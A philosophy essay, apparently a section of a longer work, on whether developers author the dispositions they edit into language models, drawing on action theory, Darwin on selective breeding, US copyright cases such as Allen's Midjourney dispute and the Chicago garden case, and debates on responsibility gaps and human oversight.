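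Wen and Zhang protected edits by training only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Edited facts then lasted as well as original ones, though this also limits what the model can learn. This may not always work, since Cheng and colleagues found that edits to Llama 2 faded even when they trained only the layers that the edits had not touched.

A developer can also repeat the edit after every update. The disposition then persists because of the developer, even though no single edit lasts. Yaffe's manipulator maintains a pattern in the same way. This method requires the developer to notice when the model has strayed. A developer who never retests may release a model that has gone back to bluffing, and will have caused the relapse without being its author.

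Suppose the hospital then fine-tunes the published model on discharge summaries, most of which sound confident, and the hedging disappears. The developer still authored the disposition in the model they released, just as a novelist still wrote the book after a film studio changes the ending. The hospital's model is a different one. The developer did not author its overconfidence, and neither did the hospital, which only wanted better summaries.

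The developer cannot treat every customer's training as outside interference, though. Companies that publish weights generally expect customers to fine-tune them, and Glass and colleagues advise those companies to encourage customers to test steered behaviour again afterwards. A developer who meant hospitals to have a model that admits uncertainty even after such training should have expected the training, so an edit that fades under it counts against the developer's control. But if a customer deliberately trains the model to bluff, the loss of the edit is little evidence about the developer's control, because few things that people make can withstand someone determined to undo them.

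## Whether an unreliable method can yield an authored result

A developer doesn't have to release the first edit they try. If it leaves the model bluffing about poets, they can discard it and make another. A method that usually fails is therefore a much bigger problem for a developer who must accept every result than for one who can test the results and keep a good one. The first premise of the central argument doesn't distinguish between these cases. Under that premise, a developer authors a disposition by editing only if "the edit" gives enough reach, selectivity, persistence and foresight, but "the edit" could mean any edit the method produces or only the one the developer keeps.

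### A lucky dart and a bad kiln

Suppose a potter shapes ten tall jars to the same design and fires them in an old kiln that cracks or warps nine of them. She keeps the tenth, which came out as she designed it. She is plainly that jar's author, even though her method works one time in ten. Now suppose a novice throws one dart at the bullseye and hits it. The novice also got what they wanted, but their claim to the result seems weaker.

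Philosophers usually ask in such cases whether the person acted intentionally. Acting intentionally is not quite the same as authorship, but both require the result to come from the person's plan and not from luck.

A low success rate doesn't rule out authorship. Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, give the example of the baseball player Albert Pujols, who in 2003 got a hit in about 36% of his official attempts, when the league average was about 26%. They argue that he got many of those hits intentionally, because they came from practised control, even though he failed too often to know, as he swung, that he was getting a hit. If they are right, someone can author a result without knowing whether the attempt will work.

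A high success rate isn't obviously enough either. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) describes a game in which you name a number from one to six, roll a die, and win unless your number comes up. You win five times in six, but each win is still luck. Kirley calls such a win a fluke, and distinguishes it from a success that merely surprises the person who achieves it. A dancer with stage fright may expect to get a difficult move wrong, but if she gets it right, she does so intentionally.

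Alfred Mele and Paul Moser likewise deny that someone who wins a dice game at favourable odds has the control that intentional action requires. Shepherd measures control by success rate, which gives the player in Kirley's game a control of 0.83. He accepts this kind of result on the grounds that reliability is the most anyone can ask for. The disagreement matters for repeated editing because a developer can get good odds by trying often enough.

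In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien suggests why luck weakens the novice's claim. In one experiment, 198 people read stories in which an expert or a clumsy marksman hits what he aims at, either in a contest or in a murder. They rated how far they agreed that he did it intentionally on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 6.65 for the expert and 5.19 for the clumsy marksman. They gave similar ratings, 6.56 and 5.35, to the claim that the outcome happened because he wanted it to. Quillien proposes that people judge an outcome intentional when the desire for it was a strong cause, and that a lucky shot makes the desire look like a weak cause, since the same man with the same desire could easily have missed.

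These findings are about how people judge, and they don't settle who is right. The proposal also explains a less obvious result from Ericson and colleagues, which Quillien discusses. Billy wants a pink gumball and has only one machine, which contains mostly pink ones. Suzy also wants a pink gumball, but she can choose between that machine and one that contains mostly grey ones. Both use the mostly pink machine and get a pink gumball. People are more willing to say that Suzy got hers intentionally, even though she and Billy had the same odds. If Suzy had wanted a grey one, she would have used the other machine, whereas Billy would probably have got a pink one whatever he wanted.

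The potter is in a similar position to Suzy. If the potter had wanted a short jar, she would have shaped short jars and kept one. The novice's dart, by contrast, might have hit the bullseye even if the novice had aimed at another part of the board.

### Control over what is kept

Suppose you want a die to show a six. You roll it until a six comes up and then leave it alone. You had no control over any of the rolls, but you had almost complete control over which number the die ended up showing, because if you had wanted a four, you would have stopped at a four instead.

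Checking can make up for poor control even over a skilled task. Kirley discusses a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a man presses hard on a stack of carbon paper, hoping to make ten legible copies, without knowing whether the writing is reaching the bottom sheet. Michael Thompson and Will Small distinguish two versions. In one, the man checks the stack, removes the good copies, and writes again on the remaining sheets until he has ten. In the other, he gets only one try. Thompson and Small think the man who checks makes ten copies intentionally, while the man with one try is more like someone who buys a winning lottery ticket. Kirley thinks the single try could still show a real ability to make ten copies at once, but agrees that the man who checks is acting intentionally.

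Checking can also turn a coincidence into something a person controls. In a case from Mele and Moser, Ann hands out blue admission slips to men and red ones to women, taking them from different pockets without looking. The slip she gives Harry is white litmus paper, which turns blue when he touches it. Harry has the right slip only by coincidence. But if Ann had looked at the slip in his hand, ready to replace it if it was the wrong colour, he would not have walked in with a blue one by coincidence.

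A developer who edits, tests and edits again is in much the same position as the man who checks his copies. The developer can be the author of a model's hedging without choosing which attempt would produce it or which weights would change. Quillien describes a similar split in people's judgments of a case in which Joan wants to kill Bill. She pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Box eight, which contains poison, opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally, but not that she intentionally opened box eight.

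So premise (1) is too strong if it requires every edit to be reliable, or the developer to foresee each edit's effects. It is more plausible if it applies only to the edit the developer keeps. That edit still needs enough reach, selectivity and persistence, but a developer who couldn't predict its effects can learn about them by testing the model before release.

### Five attempts

Repeated attempts can look very effective on paper. Suppose each edit has a 0.4 chance of producing the intended disposition, close to the average success rate that Yang and colleagues found for simple factual corrections. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is

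$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 = 1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92.$$

But attempts on the same model are rarely independent. The 0.4 might be an average over dispositions that are easy to edit and others that are hard, and a developer who picks a hard one will keep failing. The table compares three ways to get the same average.

| Chance that a single attempt works | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 20 attempts |
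|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for every disposition | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 for half of dispositions, 0.1 for the rest | 70% | 94% |
| 0.8 for half of dispositions, 0 for the rest | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, fifteen more attempts make almost no difference, because the failures all have a cause that retrying does not remove.

Many of the failures in earlier experiments were of this kind. The word "not" had no effect on any of the editing methods that Liu and colleagues tested, and Braun's steering vectors tended to fail on the same behaviours regardless of the kind of prompt used to create them. Trying a thousand strengths of the doubt vector would not have separated its effect on answers about the minor poet from its effect on answers about the capital of France.

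A developer can change methods after a failure. A potter who notices that the jars nearest the kiln door always crack will move the next batch, and a developer who finds that ROME's edits fail when prompts are reworded can switch to training on documents. These attempts aren't independent either, but the dependence helps because each attempt can correct for earlier failures.

### What a test can establish

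Suppose that every edit that works passes the developer's test, but that a fifth of the edits that don't work pass too. If $p$ is the chance that an edit works and $q$ the share of failed edits that pass, the chance that an edit which passes really works is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}.$$

With $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.2$, this is $0.4/0.52$, or about 77%. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make the developer more likely to find an edit that passes, but they don't make a passing edit more likely to work.

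If only one edit in twenty works, only about 21% of the edits that pass the same test will have worked ($0.05/0.24$). Testing therefore makes up for an unreliable method only if the test is very good. The potter has such a test because she can see whether a jar has warped. Developers' tests have often been much worse, like the fact-editing benchmarks that leaked the answer.

Choosing the best of several edits also inflates its score. Suppose five edits each have a true reach of 70%, and the developer tests each one on a different random set of 50 questions. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest will average around 77%. The developer should therefore test the chosen edit again on new questions. Goodfire similarly suggests using one set of interpretability techniques to train a model and a different set to test it.

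A good test can support conclusions about questions the developer never tried. If 300 questions drawn at random from everything users ask produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 1% of such questions. But this result doesn't apply to kinds of question that users haven't yet asked, or to the model after its next round of training.

One might object that a test only reveals what the edit has already done. Suppose two developers make the same edit and it works the first time. One releases the model untested, while the other tests it first and would have started again if the edit had failed. Their models are identical, so the second developer may seem to have no better claim to be the author.

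The same reasoning applied to a developer who read a forecast of a side effect and would have gone ahead regardless. A developer who tests is different, because the model they release depends on their plan across more possible outcomes. If the edit had failed, they would have released another model or none. Yaffe's manipulator has the same kind of control, even if the person never strays and the manipulator never has to step in.

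On this view, a developer who relies on testing has authored a disposition only as far as their evidence about the result extends. Suppose they tested the model on drugs and poets but had no evidence about unopened files, and it turns out to hedge about those too. They intended this, but they would have kept the model even if it hadn't hedged about files, so testing adds nothing to their claim to have authored that part of the disposition. That claim depends on how reliably this kind of edit carries over from one subject to another, and the experiments with fact editing and steering give little reason for confidence that it does.

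### The breeder's objection

If the result depends so heavily on testing edits and keeping the good ones, editing begins to look like selective breeding, which Goodfire contrasted it with. A breeder pairs animals and keeps the best offspring, and an editor who makes several changes and keeps the best one seems to do the same. The developer who appeared to specify a disposition directly would then have only chosen a process, as a developer who fine-tunes does.

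The obvious reply is that the developer chooses which edits to keep by testing them against a specification. Before making any edits, the developer can write down when the model should hedge, choose the test questions, and set a pass mark. The content of the disposition then comes from the developer, who decided it before any model had it.

But breeders can also specify the result they want in advance. In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his book on domesticated animals and plants, Charles Darwin calls selection "methodical" when someone tries to change a breed according to "some predetermined standard". Selection is "unconscious" when people keep the animals they value most and, over time, change the breed a great deal without meaning to. Darwin adds that one kind shades into the other. A written specification therefore doesn't distinguish editors from breeders, since it only separates careful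 selectors from careless ones.

It may be better to accept the comparison and deny that it rules out authorship. Suppose a breeder wants hens with white crests, keeps only the birds that come closest, and after many generations has a flock of them. She didn't design the genes, but the hens have white crests because she wanted them to, so the crests are her doing in a way that the hens' digestion is not.

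This answer takes away some of the editor's advantage, because the choice of tool matters less than it seemed to when Goodfire drew the contrast. If selecting against a specification is enough, a developer who fine-tunes twenty models and keeps the one that meets a written standard has the same kind of claim to authorship as one who makes twenty edits and does the same. A developer who trains a model, finds out what disposition it has, and releases it regardless has a weaker claim.

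Selection can also supply only a limited amount of content. Choosing one candidate out of five settles at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ yes-or-no questions about the result, and choosing one out of a thousand settles about ten. A disposition to admit uncertainty has to work correctly for questions about drugs, poets, files and many other subjects. Unless getting one of these right usually brings the others with it, no developer could get them all right by picking from a handful of random changes. Most of the content must already be in the candidates. It supports the developer's claim to authorship if it is there because the developer aimed the edits at it, as the potter shaped every jar to her design. If the model's original training happened to supply it, the developer has mostly found the disposition rather than made it.

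### Six hundred prompts

An American lawsuit raises a similar question about pictures. As Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains, Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to refine an image with the AI system Midjourney. The image won first place at the Colorado State Fair, but the US Copyright Office refused to register it, and Allen sued.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, because it gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The office tried a detailed prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system determined the breed and pose, and it added a human hand holding the newspaper. A publishers' association had told the office that someone who keeps prompting until the picture is right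 is no different from a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Authors Guild compared repeated prompting to spinning a roulette wheel.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), government lawyers asked the court to rule for the office without a trial. In July, Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

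Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, so the case won't settle who authored a disposition. But the office's reasoning is still useful, and it doesn't count against unreliable methods as such. Officials say the test is how much control a person has, not how predictable the result is. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself.

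The office objects that prompts leave most of the picture undecided. This is less of a problem for a disposition, which can be as simple as a rule about when to hedge. A developer can state the whole rule and test the model against it, while no prompt describes everything in a picture. The developer's claim to the rule is therefore stronger than Allen's claim to the image. The model's exact phrasing when it hedges, however, is like the breed of the cat, and it isn't the developer's doing unless they specified it or selected for it.

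### Releasing a model with a known disposition

Suppose the tests also show that the edited model has a habit nobody planned. It asks users what they already know about the subject before it hedges. The developer likes this and releases the model. Knowingly releasing it might seem to make the habit the developer's own.

The law gives some support to the idea that an unreliable method can yield an authored result. The Copyright Office's report cites a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings, in which an American court suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting slip as his own. But the office denies that adopting an AI system's output is enough by itself. It quotes the law professor Daniel Gervais, who imagines going to a gallery to look for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finding one that fits, which wouldn't make him its author.

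In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* (1999), the philosopher Risto Hilpinen gives three conditions for being an artifact's author. The object's existence and some of its properties must depend on the person's intention to make something of a certain kind, the object must fit some description of what they intended to make, and they must accept that it fits. Releasing a model can show that the developer accepts it, but can't make an existing habit depend on an intention the developer formed only afterwards.

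Accepting a result is sometimes enough to author it. Hilpinen notes that if you scrawl something illegible at the bottom of a contract and accept it as your signature, it is your signature. If an artist puts a piece of driftwood in a gallery, some philosophers say the artist authored the driftwood as a work of art. But nobody thinks the artist authored the curve of the wood. A model's habit of asking questions is like that curve, since the model would ask them whether or not anyone approved.

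Hilpinen also allows an author's intentions to change during the work, and says that the final ones are what count. A potter might see an accidental red streak on one jar, decide she wants it, and fire more jars until she gets another with the same streak. The streak on the later jar is there because she wanted it. Similarly, a developer who notices the model's questions can add them to the specification and reject any later version that no longer produces them.

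Whether releasing a model adds to the developer's authorship or only expresses approval therefore depends on what else they would have been willing to release. If they would have released the model whether or not it asked questions, they have only approved of the habit. If they had two finished models, only one of which asked questions, and released that one because it did, then their choice is why the assistant people use asks questions, even though they didn't put the habit into the model.

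## Partial and shared authorship, and responsibility without it

A developer may test many edits and find that even the best one changes the model's behavior only slightly. Suppose it makes the model hedge on one more drug question in every twenty. The developer has clearly influenced the model, but it is less clear whether such a small influence gives the developer a small share of authorship or none.

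### Carl's snacks

Alfred Mele describes a case with the same odds. Carl has resolved to go six months without snacks. He feels a few moderate urges a day and can always resist them, but occasionally gives in. A manipulator starts flashing subliminal "snack" messages at him. The messages give him about one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about 5% of these. As De Marco and Cyr report, Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility for the extra snacks depends on whether the urges arose normally or came from the manipulator.

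Carl can be responsible for the snacks even if the manipulator has some claim to have authored them, so who authored them is a separate question. Over 180 days he eats about nine extra snacks. He would not have eaten any of these if the manipulator had sent no messages, or if he had resisted, as he nearly always does. The manipulator could not have counted on any one message leading to a snack. By Shepherd's measure, the manipulator's control over whether it did is 0.05. So each extra snack looks like Carl's doing, though the manipulator helped cause it.

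The messages give the manipulator very little control over each snack but a great deal over the total. If Carl's responses are independent, the chance that he eats at least four extra snacks in six months is about 98%. A manipulator who planned for that total, and did not care which days he ate them, would almost always succeed.

A developer with a weak edit has the same kind of control over totals, but it doesn't help much. An edit that adds a hedge to one in twenty answers would add about 50,000 hedges over a million drug questions, almost exactly as planned. But the developer wanted more hedges only where the evidence is thin.

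If Carl gave in more often, the messages would settle more of what he does. Suppose the manipulator tosses a coin at each of many moments when Carl would not otherwise eat a snack, and sends a message on heads. If Carl gives in to a share $r$ of the resulting urges, the messages explain this share of the variation in his snacking at those moments:

$$\frac{r}{2-r}$$

| Share of induced urges Carl gives in to | Share of the variation that the messages explain |
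|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

The rest depends on whatever makes Carl resist on one occasion and not on another. The manipulator's share rises smoothly, and no rate stands out as the point where the manipulator becomes an author. That favours the view that authorship is proportional to control, on which a manipulator at 5% has a share too small to mention.

The rate doesn't show *why* Carl gives in, though. The manipulator might have made the messages so strong that Carl can hardly resist them, which would put him closer to Sally's position. Or the messages might be as mild as ever, and Carl might have stopped caring about his resolution in the fourth month. The manipulator succeeds 95% of the time in both cases, but in the second the success is due in large part to Carl.

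One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what else the manipulator could have made Carl do. If messages about going for a run would have worked just as well, the manipulator has real control over what Carl does, but if only "snack" works, the manipulator can do little more than trigger what Carl was already inclined to do. Bas and Novak suggested that steering mostly strengthens tendencies a model already has. If so, a steering vector's high success rate may similarly overstate the developer's share of authorship.

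### Part of a disposition, or a weak hold on all of it

Partial authorship can also mean full authorship of one part, as when one person writes a song's words and another writes its tune.

Suppose a fifth of a developer's test questions are about drugs. One edit makes the model hedge correctly on every drug question and changes nothing else. Another makes it hedge correctly on a fifth of the questions in every subject, with no discernible pattern. Both edits have a reach of 20%. The first gives the developer a good claim to have authored a narrow disposition to admit uncertainty about drugs. The second gives the developer weak control over a broad disposition, no part of which they can identify as their own work.

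Experiments have produced both patterns. ROME's edits to moral judgments were reliable but narrow, and a response to one description of an action is hardly a disposition. Braun's steering vectors applied to every question but worked unevenly. An average score doesn't show which pattern a developer has produced, so a fair claim to partial authorship requires results broken down by subject and wording.

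### Habermas on parents as co-authors

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas discusses parents who choose their child's genes to give the child traits they prefer, rather than to prevent a disease. He argues that this single decision at the start of the child's life makes the parents its co-authors, and that the child may no longer be able to see herself as its sole author.

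Habermas thinks raising a child differs from choosing her genes. As she grows up, she can argue with her parents about how they raised her and later reject much of it, but arguing cannot change the genes they chose. If they chose genes for musical talent and she turns out to dislike music, she will still have the talent and know what they meant her to do with it.

Critics reply that genes fix too little of a life for this to be co-authorship. Identical twins grow into different people with different lives. Genes that favour musical talent do not determine which instrument someone plays, or whether they find a teacher or practise. Parents who choose genes act as Diana did but without her knowledge, which leaves them much closer to Carl's manipulator.

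Habermas anticipated part of this reply. He held that his argument does not depend on how far genes determine what a person becomes, because a child's self-understanding could change merely from learning that somebody designed her. Twin studies therefore do not undermine his argument, but it becomes an argument about self-understanding rather than authorship. Parents who falsely told their daughter that they had chosen her genes could also disturb her self-understanding, yet they would not have authored anything about her except perhaps the disturbance. The critics' point about how little genes determine is the one relevant to authorship.

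A brittle edit supports Habermas's critics even more clearly than genes do. Rewording a question can be enough to avoid the edit's effect, whereas a child has the same genes in every situation. Later training may also remove the edit, and Habermas's contrast between genes and upbringing relied on genes being permanent.

However, the critics' reply is strongest against co-authorship of a whole life. If parents could choose a gene that reliably produced red hair, they could author the red hair while deciding very little else about their child. Similarly, a developer whose edit was deep and durable could author one disposition without controlling much of the rest of the model. The reply counts against authorship by editing because current edits are brittle, and it would no longer do so if they stopped being brittle.

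### A garden in Chicago

Philosophers can leave "enough control" vague, but courts have to decide whether a particular person counts as an author. In *Chapman Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, had to decide whether a person counted as a garden's author.

In 1984 the painter Chapman Kelley planted two oval beds of wildflowers in a Chicago park, each nearly as big as a football field. He chose between 48 and 60 species and arranged them to bloom in sequence, with the brightest colours towards the centre. Some plants then spread into their neighbours' space, others died, and birds and wind brought seeds nobody had chosen. Kelley and volunteers pruned, weeded and replanted. In 2004 the park authority cut the garden to less than half its size and made the ovals into rectangles. Kelley sued under a law that lets some artists object when others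 distort their work.

The Seventh Circuit accepted that the garden was original, but held that "gardens are planted and cultivated, not authored". Most of what visitors see in a garden comes from natural forces, and choosing where the plants go at the start is not the kind of authorship that copyright requires. The court added that designers can claim copyright in their written plans for a garden.

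If the same standard applied to language models, a developer would have authored a written specification for when the model should hedge, but not the hedging that resulted from it. The comparison is fairly close, since an editor introduces a change into a model whose original training determines most of how it then behaves.

The court gave little weight to Kelley's tending of the garden, though. The ovals and the sequence of colours were his idea, and he and his volunteers worked to keep them in order, as Yaffe's manipulator would. To the extent that they succeeded, it seems natural to say he authored that pattern, though not the shape of any petal. A developer who keeps repairing a model's hedging has a similar claim to having authored the pattern of hedging.

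### Commissions, maps and prompts

Allen's dispute over his Midjourney image depends on a different kind of comparison. In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office reasons partly from cases in which one person directs another's work. In one, a nonprofit commissioned a sculpture. The Supreme Court held that the artist who designed and made it was an author, and an appeals court said that the nonprofit's detailed suggestions and directions were not enough to make it an author too. In another, a man told a printer exactly how to rescale and print a collection of maps. He was the author because the printer only carried out his instructions.

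Someone who gives instructions therefore counts as the author only if carrying them out is "rote or mechanical". The office concludes that prompts alone did not meet this standard with the AI systems then available. It says future systems might give users enough control to make the system's part mechanical.

American law also sets a threshold for sharing authorship. A joint author has to contribute something that copyright would protect by itself, and a person who merely describes what a commissioned work should look like has not done so. Carl's manipulator, at 5%, would presumably get no share under such a rule, but a tiny share under the proportional view.

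The office more readily recognizes authorship of part of a work. A person who feeds their own drawing into an AI system keeps the copyright in whatever parts of it remain visible in the output, and a person who creatively selects or arranges the system's outputs can claim copyright in that selection or arrangement. By January 2025 the office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, each registration covering only the human contribution. It seems fair to give similar partial credit to a developer whose edit works for drugs but fails for poets.

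Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image that its owner said was made by a computer alone. The firm says it appears settled that an AI system cannot be the recognised author of a copyrighted work, but Allen's case, on how much a person can claim through prompting, was still undecided.

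*Shape shifters*, a peer-reviewed article on living art, argues that the court in the garden case distorted the legal definition of a "fixed" work, and that its ruling is better explained by an assumption that a garden cannot be a copyright "work" at all. If that is right, the ruling is weaker evidence of how much control Kelley had than it appears to be.

Copyright's purpose limits both comparisons. American copyright exists to encourage new works by giving authors exclusive rights for a limited time, and a court enforcing those rights needs something stable to compare with an alleged copy. The judges in Kelley's case asked when a garden would become fixed, whether at planting, first blossom or full bloom. We can ask whose doing a model's hedging is without identifying such a moment.

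American law also denies copyright in any idea, procedure, system or method, no matter who devised it or how exactly they carried it out. This excludes a rule such as "Hedge when the evidence is thin", even if the developer has all of Diana's control over the model. Failing to qualify for copyright is therefore not by itself evidence that a developer's control was too weak for authorship.

### Blame for releasing what one cannot control

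A developer whose edit was too weak for authorship might seem to have the excuse that the model's bluffing was not the developer's doing.

Suppose a man fires a gun into the air above a crowded square. He cannot control where the bullet lands, but if it hits someone, nobody would accept that as an excuse. He controlled whether to fire, and he should have known that he could not control where the bullet went.

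A developer who releases a badly controlled model is open to the same charge. Suppose tests show that an edited model still bluffs on a fifth of questions with thin evidence, and a pharmacy's customers will ask 10,000 such questions a month. The developer can expect about 2,000 bluffs a month but can't identify any of them in advance. That is too little foresight to make any particular bluff the developer's work, but enough to show that the model was not ready for a pharmacy.

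So a lack of control can weaken a developer's claim to authorship while strengthening the case for blame. The developer is blamed for releasing the model, which they did control. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew or should have found out, how bad the likely harm was, and whether they could have taken precautions, such as keeping the model away from medical questions. Someone who deliberately trained the model to bluff would face a different and usually more serious charge, because they would have authored the bluffing as well as released the model. The careless developer is more like someone who goes ahead despite a foreseen side effect, except that the developer may not have tried to foresee it.

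### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems could leave nobody responsible for their behaviour, which he called a "responsibility gap". As 4TU.Ethics' *Responsible AI* (2025) summarises his argument, people can be responsible for a system's behaviour only if they have knowledge of it and control over it. A system that learns from its surroundings becomes very hard, and perhaps impossible, to predict and control. Society must then either use such systems with nobody responsible for what they do or keep human responsibility by not introducing them.

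The example of the man with the gun shows where this argument is weakest. People are often to blame for harm even when they controlled only the risk of it and not whether it happened. Many harms from an unpredictable model would therefore leave no gap in responsibility, because someone took an unreasonable risk by building, selling or using it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone was careful. Suppose a developer tested an edited model thoroughly and a hospital checked it again, but it still bluffed about one drug because of an interaction that nobody could reasonably have found. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that such a case reveals a responsibility gap. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault, and that when blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They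 think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine has too little control over its own behaviour to keep the risk morally acceptable.

This moves attention from assigning blame afterwards to deciding beforehand whether a system is fit for use. A control gap is a shortfall from acceptable risk, whereas a developer's claim to authorship depends on how well the model matches a plan. The model that learned to be cautious from a contractor's misplaced drug leaflets might be safe even though nobody authored its caution. A model carefully designed to mislead patients would be unacceptable despite having an author.

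Other philosophers try to show who has to answer for harm when nobody is at fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, discuss AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. They start from a theory of meaningful human control with two conditions:

- Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.
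- Tracing requires at least one person in the system's design or operation who understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

A system can respond to immediate reasons but not to the broader reasons behind them. A self-driving car might brake and merge correctly but fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. An edited model that hedged about two drugs and then recommended taking both would follow the developer's instruction but defeat its purpose.

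Baum and colleagues propose that, before an agent starts work, whoever deploys it should set out rules, values and conditions for calling in a human, and afterwards inspect what the agent did and revise them. That person is answerable for what the agent does even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. In the hospital case, the hospital would be answerable for the bluff even though it neither edited the model nor was careless. The same reasoning plausibly extends to the developer, who could have taken precautions earlier still.

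One may object that this makes people responsible too easily. Almost anyone involved in a product's history could have taken some further precaution, including the company that supplied the computers. This result is not absurd, because it takes less to be answerable than to be to blame, but some principle is still needed to determine whose precautions matter.

Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, argues that such a principle has to be normative. Tracing usually relies on who caused an outcome and who knew about it, but Kuilman thinks these facts do not accurately determine who is responsible, partly because designers cannot identify everything they do not know. A system may also encourage a user to act in a certain way without forcing them, and causal facts alone do not show whether the designer should answer for what the user then does. Someone has to decide what designers,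 deployers and users owe each other. If so, measurements of an edit's reach or persistence can inform a judgment of responsibility but cannot replace it.

### Why the model does not become the author by default

One might argue that a disposition the developer did not author must be the model's own. This assumes that every disposition has an author, and that the author can only be the developer or the model.

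But a disposition need not have any author, as Natalie's case showed. Such cases are common in ordinary life. Suppose two parents do everything they can to make their son outgoing, and he grows up shy. His shyness is not their doing, but it does not follow that he made himself shy. He may have wished all along that he were not.

The list of candidate authors should also include others who may have shaped the disposition, such as a customer who fine-tuned the model or someone who wrote a specification for an earlier version. Most people whose writing ended up in the training data had no plan for any model, so they caused parts of the model's character without authoring them.

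The phrase "the model's own" is also ambiguous. Fragility is a glass's own disposition in the sense that it belongs to the glass and not to the person who packed it, but the glass did not author its fragility. In the same sense, a tendency to hedge can belong to a model no matter who authored it, or even if no one did.

A model would have to meet the same conditions as a developer to be the author of its own disposition. Mele's Chuck, who deliberately made himself cruel, met them, but Sally, who woke up with much the same character, did not. If a developer's edit missed most of its targets, that is no evidence that the model resembles Chuck.

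The U.S. Copyright Office denies authorship to the person who writes the prompts, but it does not award it to the AI system either. It says the system cannot even be a joint author, partly because it cannot intend to merge its contribution with the user's. Because the law requires authors to be human anyway, the Office's position leaves open whether a model could author something in the wider sense, but it does show that an institution can accept that some works have no author.

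A model might have a better claim to authorship of another model's dispositions than of its own. When GPT-6 Astra repaired the small Qwen model, it did much of what a human editor does. It is hard to say whether Astra had a plan in the sense that authorship requires. Even if it did, Astra would be the author of the fix, and Qwen would still have had no part in authoring its own new disposition.
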